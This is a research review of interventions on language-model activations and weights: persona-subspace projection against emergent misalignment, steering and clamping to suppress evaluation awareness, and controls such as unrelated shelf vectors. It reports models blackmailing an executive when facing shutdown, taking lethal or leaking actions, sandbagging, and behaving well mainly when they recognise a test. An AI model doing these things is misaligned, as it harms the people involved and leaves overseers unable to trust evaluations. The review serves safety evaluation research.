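- **The behaviours may not be separable.** Being a reckless financial adviser is plausibly one part of the broader disposition. In that case, no intervention could remove the disposition and keep the narrow behaviour.
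- **An important test is missing.** Nadaf did not check whether the model could still portray a bad character on request. The projection may have removed a structure specific to misalignment, or it may have removed the ability to represent characters more generally.

The third reason is convincing because Nadaf built the subspace by contrasting reckless with careful guidance in four domains, including finance. The projection therefore removed a direction close to the lesson.

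A related experiment suggests that the projection may have removed a more general ability. Nadaf prevented another fine-tune from writing along directions shared by the weights of three misaligned models. This slightly reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers, but also reduced its score on a measure of its ability to portray bad characters from 9.31 to 3.50. With random directions, the same constraint gave a score of 9.56. The shared directions are not the persona subspace, so this result doesn't show what the projection removed.

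A test of this ability would also need the ordinary fine-tuned model as a baseline. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning can itself reduce a model's ability to represent distinct characters.

Nadaf switched the projection off before testing, which leaves another possible explanation. During training, the coordinates in the subspace were always zero at the three layers. During testing, they returned to ordinary values, which the model had not encountered while learning the bad advice. The model may have learned to give that advice only when the coordinates are zero. Testing the trained model with the projection still on would check this, but Nadaf's list of experiments does not include that condition. If misaligned answers appeared in that test, the training would have produced the disposition to give them but tied it to the zeroed coordinates.

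Drake and Eberstadt offer better evidence that broad misalignment can fall while a model keeps the narrow behaviour it was trained on. They fine-tuned the 32B model on insecure code with LoRA, a method that trains small additional matrices instead of all the weights. They projected out the persona direction throughout training and likewise switched the projection off for testing. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, but only to 4.4% when they projected out a random direction instead. The model still wrote insecure code at a rate of 8.0%, compared with 10.4% with the random direction.

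The narrow measure here is the security of the model's code, which does not depend on the alignment score, so the result avoids the main problem with Nadaf's measure. But each condition had only one training run, and the difference is about 13 misaligned answers against 35 out of 800.

### Editing the weights after training

As a possible defence, Nadaf tried three edits to permanently remove the subspace associated with the disposition from the weights, but none removed the disposition. He measured their effect by the difference between the log-probabilities the model assigned to a misaligned answer and to an aligned one of similar length, and did not judge any generated answers. The difference is in nats, and an increase of 1 nat multiplies the ratio of the misaligned answer's probability to the aligned one's by about 2.7.

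**Separating misalignment from the ability to portray it.** Nadaf estimated a direction for being a misaligned assistant in the original model and removed the part that overlapped with directions for portraying villains on request. He then edited the weights of three layers so that they could not write along the remaining direction. The preference for misaligned answers fell by 0.23 nats, while the ability to portray villains fell by 0.46 nats. This gave no evidence that the edit selectively removed misalignment, though the test was too imprecise to rule out a small selective effect.

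Nadaf took three published misaligned models and removed the part of the fine-tuning weight change that lay in the persona subspace. That part made up 0.3% of the change by size. Removing it did not reduce broad misalignment more than the narrow behaviour in any of the models.

Nadaf edited the original model's attention and MLP output matrices at layers 18, 24 and 30 so that they could not write along the subspace. He then added the persona direction to the activations and recorded the smallest strength that raised the preference for misaligned answers by 4 nats. That strength was 0.15 with and without the edit, on a scale where 1 is the length of a typical activation. Measured from its own starting point, the edited model's preference also rose about 1.2 times as fast with strength as the unedited model's.

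Nadaf then extracted the persona subspace again from the edited model, which works like a refit check. The edit failed this check, because about 97% of the re-extracted subspace lay inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to clear. There had been no further training, but the other 45 layers could still write to the same part of the residual stream.

The unchanged threshold of 0.15 is weaker evidence that the disposition survived. Adding the direction to the activations bypasses the edited matrices, so the edit had little chance of raising the threshold. The test shows that later layers still respond to the direction. Nadaf made this edit only to the original, aligned model, so the test can't show whether it would help a model that was already misaligned.

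He also tested the edited model with a prompt designed to bring misalignment back. The preference for misaligned answers increased, but the main text and the appendix are inconsistent about whether it reached the 4-nat threshold.

The edits either left the subspace in the activations or removed very little of the weight change, so their failure is not evidence against necessity. They do show that removing a subspace from a few weight matrices can leave it almost intact in the activations. Nadaf limits the conclusion further because all three edits assumed that directions found in the activations are also the right ones to remove from the weights. He did not edit the directions shared by the three misaligned models' weight changes.

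### Projection and steering during training

Projecting a persona direction out during training lowered misalignment in both studies, but steering away from it raised misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned all the weights of a 7B model on bad medical advice while subtracting a fixed multiple of its persona direction from the activations. Misaligned answers rose from 24.0% to 51.2% in the first training run, and from 24.2% to 49.7% on average over three runs. Steering along random vectors of the same length gave rates between 15.5% and 19.4%, so the increase was specific to the persona direction.

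They suggest that training compensates for the subtraction. For example, suppose the model fits its training data best when its coordinate along the persona direction is 5. If steering subtracts 4 throughout training, the weights must learn to produce a coordinate of 9. When the steering stops, the weights still produce 9, so the persona is stronger than it would have been without steering. Projection sets the coordinate to 0 whatever the weights produce at that layer, so training cannot improve the fit by raising the value they produce there.

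Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing the direction can backfire when the training data are openly harmful, as with bad medical advice, but works when the harm is hidden, as in insecure code. Nadaf's result counts against this, because risky financial advice is also openly harmful and projection still reduced misaligned answers to zero. The difference between steering and projection is a more likely explanation, but not a certain one, because the studies also differed in model size, training method and direction. Projecting the direction out of the 7B model while training it on the same medical advice would separate these explanations.

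The effect of removal also depends on the data the direction came from. Drake and Eberstadt found that ablating a direction taken from insecure code did not stop misalignment caused by bad medical advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), a similar ablation in a different model, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, increased misalignment, although ablating the model's own direction reduced it. Nadaf's subspace worked for both financial and sports advice, but he had extracted it using examples from both domains.

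Response length in the training data can matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few aligned examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately and make models resistant to it. Much of this effect was due to differences in response length, and the models could become misaligned again after the researchers matched the lengths. A claim that misalignment requires a direction therefore needs testing on several training sets, with features such as response length held constant.

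## Evaluation awareness: unrelated vectors that change the same behaviour

The experiments so far used interventions to explain a behaviour. Developers also use interventions to check whether they can trust a safety test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, writes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models can recognise that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour as a result, which is called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its good scores are weak evidence of how it will behave in deployment.

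To check whether a model's good behaviour depends on recognising a test, developers push its activations away from a direction linked to being tested, then run the test again. If harmful actions become more common, they infer that some of the good behaviour depended on that recognition. They are then claiming that the recognition itself was necessary, not just the activations' coordinate along the direction.

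Suppose a model blackmails someone in none of 100 test runs, but in 20 of 100 when it is steered to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. The steering clearly had an effect, but the necessity claim is that without steering, the model would have held back in those 20 runs because it recognised the test. The vector may also have weakened whatever normally stops the model from blackmailing people, whether or not it is being tested. In that case, the unsteered model might behave just as well in deployment. A result of no blackmail under steering can mislead too, because the steering may have failed to remove the recognition.

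### Anthropic's experiments on Claude

Anthropic reported experiments of this kind in the system card (the safety report published with a model) for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model gave no misaligned answers in pre-release safety tests, but that its written reasoning mentioned being evaluated over 80% of the time. Anthropic steered the model with sparse autoencoder features related to evaluations, and with differences between paired prompts, such as one that presented a scenario as real and another that presented it as fictional. The steering reduced how often the model mentioned being tested, and sometimes increased misaligned answers.

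Similar steering on Claude Opus 4.5 also reduced these mentions but had little effect on misalignment. The model's good behaviour may not have depended on recognising tests, or the steering, which covered only one middle layer, may have suppressed the mentions without stopping the model from recognising tests.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* (a collection of short posts), compared several vectors. Steering against one called "Testing vs. Conversation" moderately increased misaligned behaviour and reduced mentions of being evaluated. The other vectors and random controls had much smaller effects on both. With the "Testing vs. Conversation" steering, Opus 4.6 was misaligned more often than unsteered Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but less often than unsteered Sonnet 4.5.

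Anthropic also estimated how often Opus 4.6 recognised the blackmail test without mentioning it, using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that the estimated rate was very high without steering. Fewer mentions of a test are therefore not enough to show that the model has stopped recognising it.

The weak effects of the random controls make it less likely that any change of the same size to the activations would have increased misalignment. But random directions are a weak control because they tend to have little effect on behaviour. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports that a random direction changed a judge's score for the model's behaviour by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the calibrated strength. This was a small check with one random seed, but it suggests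 that a useful control should be built in the same way as the vector under test.

### Which problems apply to clamps

Anthropic steered these models rather than clamping them, so test prompts and ordinary prompts still differed along the direction. A clamp would have removed that difference, which later layers could use to distinguish tests from ordinary prompts.

Overlap with other directions is a problem for both methods. Suppose the coordinate along an evaluation direction averages 12 on test prompts and 10 on ordinary ones, and the direction has a cosine of 0.3 with one that drives refusal. Each operation then also changes the average test prompt's coordinate along the refusal direction:

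| Operation on the evaluation direction | Change along it | Change along the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, α = −10 | −10 | −3 |
| Clamp to the ordinary mean, 10 | −2 | −0.6 |
| Ablation | −12 | −3.6 |

Clamping to the ordinary mean has the smallest side effect here, and ablation has the largest. A clamp therefore avoids the problem of large pushes only if it sets a value close to those the model normally produces.

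Unrelated directions are also weaker controls for clamping to ordinary values than for steering. When an activation's coordinate along a direction hardly varies, clamping that coordinate to an ordinary value barely changes the activation.

### Book shelves and blackmail

AISI's Model Transparency Team replicated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model released in February 2026. The team used a blackmail scenario from Anthropic's agentic misalignment research, in which Anthropic had found that leading models sometimes took harmful actions. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an article by Smith labelled as AI-generated, summarises the results.

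The team steered all layers at once and used mathematics and tool-use benchmarks to check that the model still worked. They derived some vectors from the contrast between evaluation and deployment, and others from sentence pairs unrelated to safety, such as "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and the same sentence with "top". The shelf vector changed blackmail rates about as much as a vector aimed at evaluation awareness did.

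The shelf vector's effect also depended on its sign. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf stopped it, and the model often wrote that it was being evaluated. A general loss of ability would not easily explain these opposite effects.

The result undermines the use of unrelated vectors as neutral baselines, but it does not show that evaluation awareness is irrelevant. The shelf vector changed how often GLM-5 mentioned a test as well as how often it blackmailed someone. It may have changed how often the model recognised the test, which then changed how often it resorted to blackmail. That would support the link between awareness and blackmail that Anthropic was looking for. The vector may also have affected the mentions and the blackmail separately.

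Some other results are harder to reconcile with a simple link. According to Smith, one vector could make GLM-5 mention evaluation less often and also make it less likely to take misaligned actions in runs where it did not mention evaluation. Increasing the vector's strength did not always increase the effect, and could reverse it.

A vector derived from two nearly identical sentences can have a large effect on the model once it is rescaled. Suppose the activations for the two shelf sentences differ by a vector of length 1, and the activations for an evaluation prompt and a deployment prompt differ by a vector of length 10. If a researcher rescales both vectors to length 5, the shelf vector becomes five times longer and the evaluation vector half as long. Any small component of the shelf vector that affects safety also grows fivefold. The shelf vector is also a difference between activations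 the model produced, so it is more likely than a random direction to lie where activations normally vary.

Directions that were not built to represent a test can also change how often a model blackmails. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* studied Gemma 3 12B in a scenario where the model faced shutdown and blackmailed an executive about two-thirds of the time. Steering with a "desperate versus calm" direction could raise or lower that rate. The direction that distinguished runs with blackmail from runs without it was much harder to steer with.

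The AISI team still believes that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour during evaluations, but wants more work before anyone relies on them. This is a reasonable conclusion. The replication covers only one scenario and one model, and on Opus 4.6 the other vectors had much smaller effects than the main one. But the comparison with a shelf vector removes one of the main reasons for attributing a change in blackmail to evaluation awareness.

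A stronger test would build vectors from many unrelated sentence pairs. If 20 of 100 such vectors changed blackmail as much as the evaluation vector did, the evaluation vector's effect would not be unusual. Researchers could also compare each vector's effect on evaluation awareness with its effect on blackmail. If evaluation awareness controls the behaviour, vectors that reduce it more should generally increase blackmail more, whatever sentences they came from.

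The team also tried vectors meant to change the purpose GLM-5 attributed to the test, such as measuring its abilities rather than its safety. Early results suggest that these vectors are at least as effective as those meant to keep the model from recognizing the test.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

One likely reason unrelated vectors change safety behaviour is that they overlap with directions that control it directly. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, using six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They found that vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness could make models more or less likely to comply with harmful requests. They also measured each vector's cosine similarity with a refusal direction extracted by Arditi and colleagues' method.

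Vectors pointing towards the refusal direction generally made models comply less, and vectors pointing away from it made them comply more. A vector's cosine with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest model.

Li and colleagues next subtracted the refusal component from each steering vector. This reduced the side effect by about 15% to 25% in most models and by about 11% in the smallest. The overlap therefore causes part of the effect, but much less of it than the strong correlation might suggest.

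An example shows how both results can be true. Let x be a vector's coordinate along the refusal direction and y its coordinate along another direction that affects safety. Suppose the vector's effect is x + 4y, and x and y are equal for every vector. The refusal coordinate then predicts the effect perfectly, yet removing it reduces the effect by only a fifth. Li and colleagues suggest that other safety directions cause some of the remaining effect, and that later layers may add the removed component back.

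Subtracting the refusal overlap from an evaluation vector would therefore not rule out a direct effect on safety. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) found that steering test awareness changed safety behaviour by different amounts, and in different directions, across models. Overlap could help explain these differences, but models may also differ in how they respond to a test they recognise.

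### Separating awareness from refusal

In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) used a clamp to examine the overlap inside models that write out their reasoning before answering. In these models, neuron j of an MLP block has a value aⱼ and adds aⱼwⱼ to the residual stream, where the weights fix the vector wⱼ.

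They compared each neuron's values in sentences that mentioned being tested with its values elsewhere in the same reasoning. They selected the neurons with the largest differences relative to their spread and held each one at its average value in the other sentences, both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote.

Before clamping, between 12.6% and 51.8% of responses mentioned a test, depending on the model and benchmark. Clamping 5,000 neurons reduced this share to at most 1.4%. Clamping 5,000 random neurons in the same layers had little effect. Accuracy on general benchmarks did not change.

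The chosen clamp value avoids the large shift that zeroing could cause, but the clamp still removes more than awareness. For example, if a neuron is at 0 on half the ordinary tokens and at 2 on the rest, clamping it to its average of 1 changes its value by 1 on every ordinary token, even though the average change is zero. Feng and colleagues also drew the random control from outside the 50,000 neurons with the largest differences, and did not match the two sets on how much the clamp changed the activations.

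The clamp also made the model QwQ-32B refuse less often. Feng and colleagues considered three possible routes:

- The reasoning no longer mentions a test, which changes the answer that follows.
- The model's unstated recognition of the test becomes weaker.
- The neurons contribute less along the refusal direction.

To test whether the clamp lowers refusals by removing mentions of a test from the reasoning, they used questions for which the reasoning never mentioned a test, with or without the clamp. Clamping 30,000 neurons still lowered refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%, while clamping random neurons lowered them only to 54.5%. The removal of such mentions therefore cannot explain the drop to 46.4%.

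For the refusal direction, they changed the clamp so that it left the MLP's output along that direction alone. If o is the normal output, Δ is the change the clamp causes and r is the unit refusal direction, the new output is

o + Δ − (r·Δ)r

On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, this restored some of the lost refusals while mentions of a test stayed rare. Feng and colleagues then used 440 questions from another benchmark, with three runs of each, to divide up the fall in refusals:

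| Source of the fall | Share |
|---|---|
| Responses that normally mention a test | 4–10% |
| Other responses, through unstated recognition or other internal changes | 39–47% |
| Neurons' contribution along the refusal direction | 48–57% |

The ranges cover different numbers of clamped neurons. The share for responses that normally mention a test is uncertain enough to be zero.

The results are good evidence that refusal does not depend much on the model writing about a test. When Feng and colleagues clamped only 1,000 neurons on AgentHarm, the model mentioned a test much less often but refused about as often as normal.

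The refusal component is less clearly a side effect. If a neuron becomes active only when the model recognises a test, and then pushes the model towards refusing, its contribution along the refusal direction would be how recognising a test increases refusals. If the neuron instead responds to any harmful request, the clamp weakens refusals unrelated to being tested. The experiment cannot distinguish these cases, because it identifies which part of the neuron's output matters but not what activates the neuron.

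Feng and colleagues propose suppressing evaluation awareness while preserving the refusal component, to make safety scores more accurate. But if the neurons make refusal more likely only when the model recognises a test, this method keeps some of the effect evaluators want to remove, and the scores will overstate how often the model would refuse in deployment.

The evidence about unstated recognition is also limited. A probe distinguished testing from deployment texts with a score of 0.814, where 0.5 is chance. Before the model had written anything, clamping 30,000 neurons lowered the probe's reading by 1.98, but clamping random neurons lowered it by 1.07. General disturbance from clamping could therefore account for more than half of the drop. Feng and colleagues treat the 39–47% share as an upper limit on the effect of unstated recognition.

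They also steered the model away from an evaluation direction for comparison. Refusals fell, but on AgentHarm the model mentioned being tested only slightly less often. This could be because the evaluation direction directly overlaps with refusal, or because steering changed the model's recognition of the test in a way it never mentioned.

### Splitting a vector about grading

A vector can also combine several differences between the prompts used to build it. One team built a steering vector for Qwen3.6-27B from prompts that said a script would check the answer and prompts that said a person would rate it. Steering towards automated grading made the model more willing to take violent actions in simulated scenarios and changed several personality measures.

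A reader pointed out that the prompts differed in two ways. They changed who graded the answer, and also whether the grader rewarded correctness or overall quality. The reader built prompts for all four combinations: a machine or a human (M or H) rewarding correctness or quality (C or Q). The average activations for these prompts give two directions:

who grades = [(MC − HC) + (MQ − HQ)]/2

what earns credit = [(MC − MQ) + (HC − HQ)]/2

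The two directions add up to MC − HQ, the contrast in the original prompts. Their cosines with the original vector were 0.66 and 0.76, so it contained a substantial amount of both. A direction for benchmarks versus the real world had a cosine of only 0.27 with the original vector.

The reader removed the overlap between the two directions and steered with each part separately. The control was a random vector with normally distributed entries, scaled to the length of the original. Each cell in the table shows the result for a strength of −0.3 on the left and +0.3 on the right. A positive strength steers towards automated grading or correctness, but the sign has no meaning for the random vector.

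| Vector | Rate of lethal actions | Rate of leaking information | Gap between grading score and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.14 / 0.84 | 0.34 / 0.92 | 5 / 32 |
| Who grades only | 0.32 / 0.74 | 0.82 / 0.90 | 8 / 30 |
| What earns credit only | 0.22 / 0.92 | 0.38 / 0.92 | 11 / 16 |
| Random | 0.54 / 0.36 | 0.94 / 0.48 | 17 / 14 |

The last column measures how far the model pursued the stated grading rule at the expense of a good answer. This depended mostly on the part about who graded, which changed the score by 22 points, compared with 5 for the part about what earned credit and 3 for the random vector. Lethal actions depended on both parts.

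The vector for what earns credit changed the rate of leaking by 0.54, but the random vector changed it by 0.46, so this is weak evidence that leaking depends on grading. Random vectors can evidently have large effects on some tests at this strength. The reader tried only one and described the work as rushed, so the table gives little idea of how much the effects of random vectors vary.

The original team split the vector another way, by comparing prompts that mentioned a human grader with prompts that did not mention grading. Steering away from the human grader along this new vector did not increase misalignment in the agentic scenarios. So the original vector's effect in those scenarios seems to come mostly from the idea of automated grading rather than from the absence of a human. Another reader proposed a shelf vector as a further control, and the team agreed that it needed such baselines.

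### Models with a known deployment behaviour

Nobody knows how Claude or GLM-5 would have behaved in the same situation if it had not recognised a test. Hua and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model to behave differently in evaluation and deployment. They continued training a Llama Nemotron model with 49 billion parameters on documents that said it uses Python type hints (labels for the kinds of data a program handles) during evaluation but not in deployment. They then trained it to follow this pattern.

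We therefore know that suppressing awareness should make the model stop adding type hints. Steering did this even when the prompt still contained a cue that the model was being tested, which is good evidence that steering can recover a model's deployment behaviour.

Hua and colleagues built their vector from the model before this training, so it could not have captured the link between tests and type hints that the training introduced. The vector could still have affected type hints directly if, for example, text about deployment resembled informal code, which often omits type hints. Steering with vectors from unrelated sentence pairs would help test for this. Steering that works on a harmless coding habit may not work on blackmail, where many other directions affect the behaviour.

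*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a similar approach, with a model that produces a marker when it treats a prompt as an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's rate close to zero on every data set, while steering vectors had a weaker effect. Telling the model that it was deployed was also less effective, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. A vector built from the contrast between evaluation and deployment may therefore miss part of what the model treats as an evaluation.

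*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) trained separate probes for recognising the situation and for choosing how to act, using a model fine-tuned to behave differently under evaluation. Steering with one of the situation probes made the model act more as it did in evaluations, without a matching increase in how often it mentioned a test. This supports measuring success by the behaviour itself, because counting mentions would have missed much of the change.

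In models without this special training, recognising a test can also be separate from acting on it. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* examined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. To identify deliberate wrong answers, the study compared the model's performance with an honest baseline and added noise to the model, so the measure did not rely on what the model wrote about its intentions. The evaluation direction distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts with a score of about 0.81, but the study concludes that it does not detect the sabotage.
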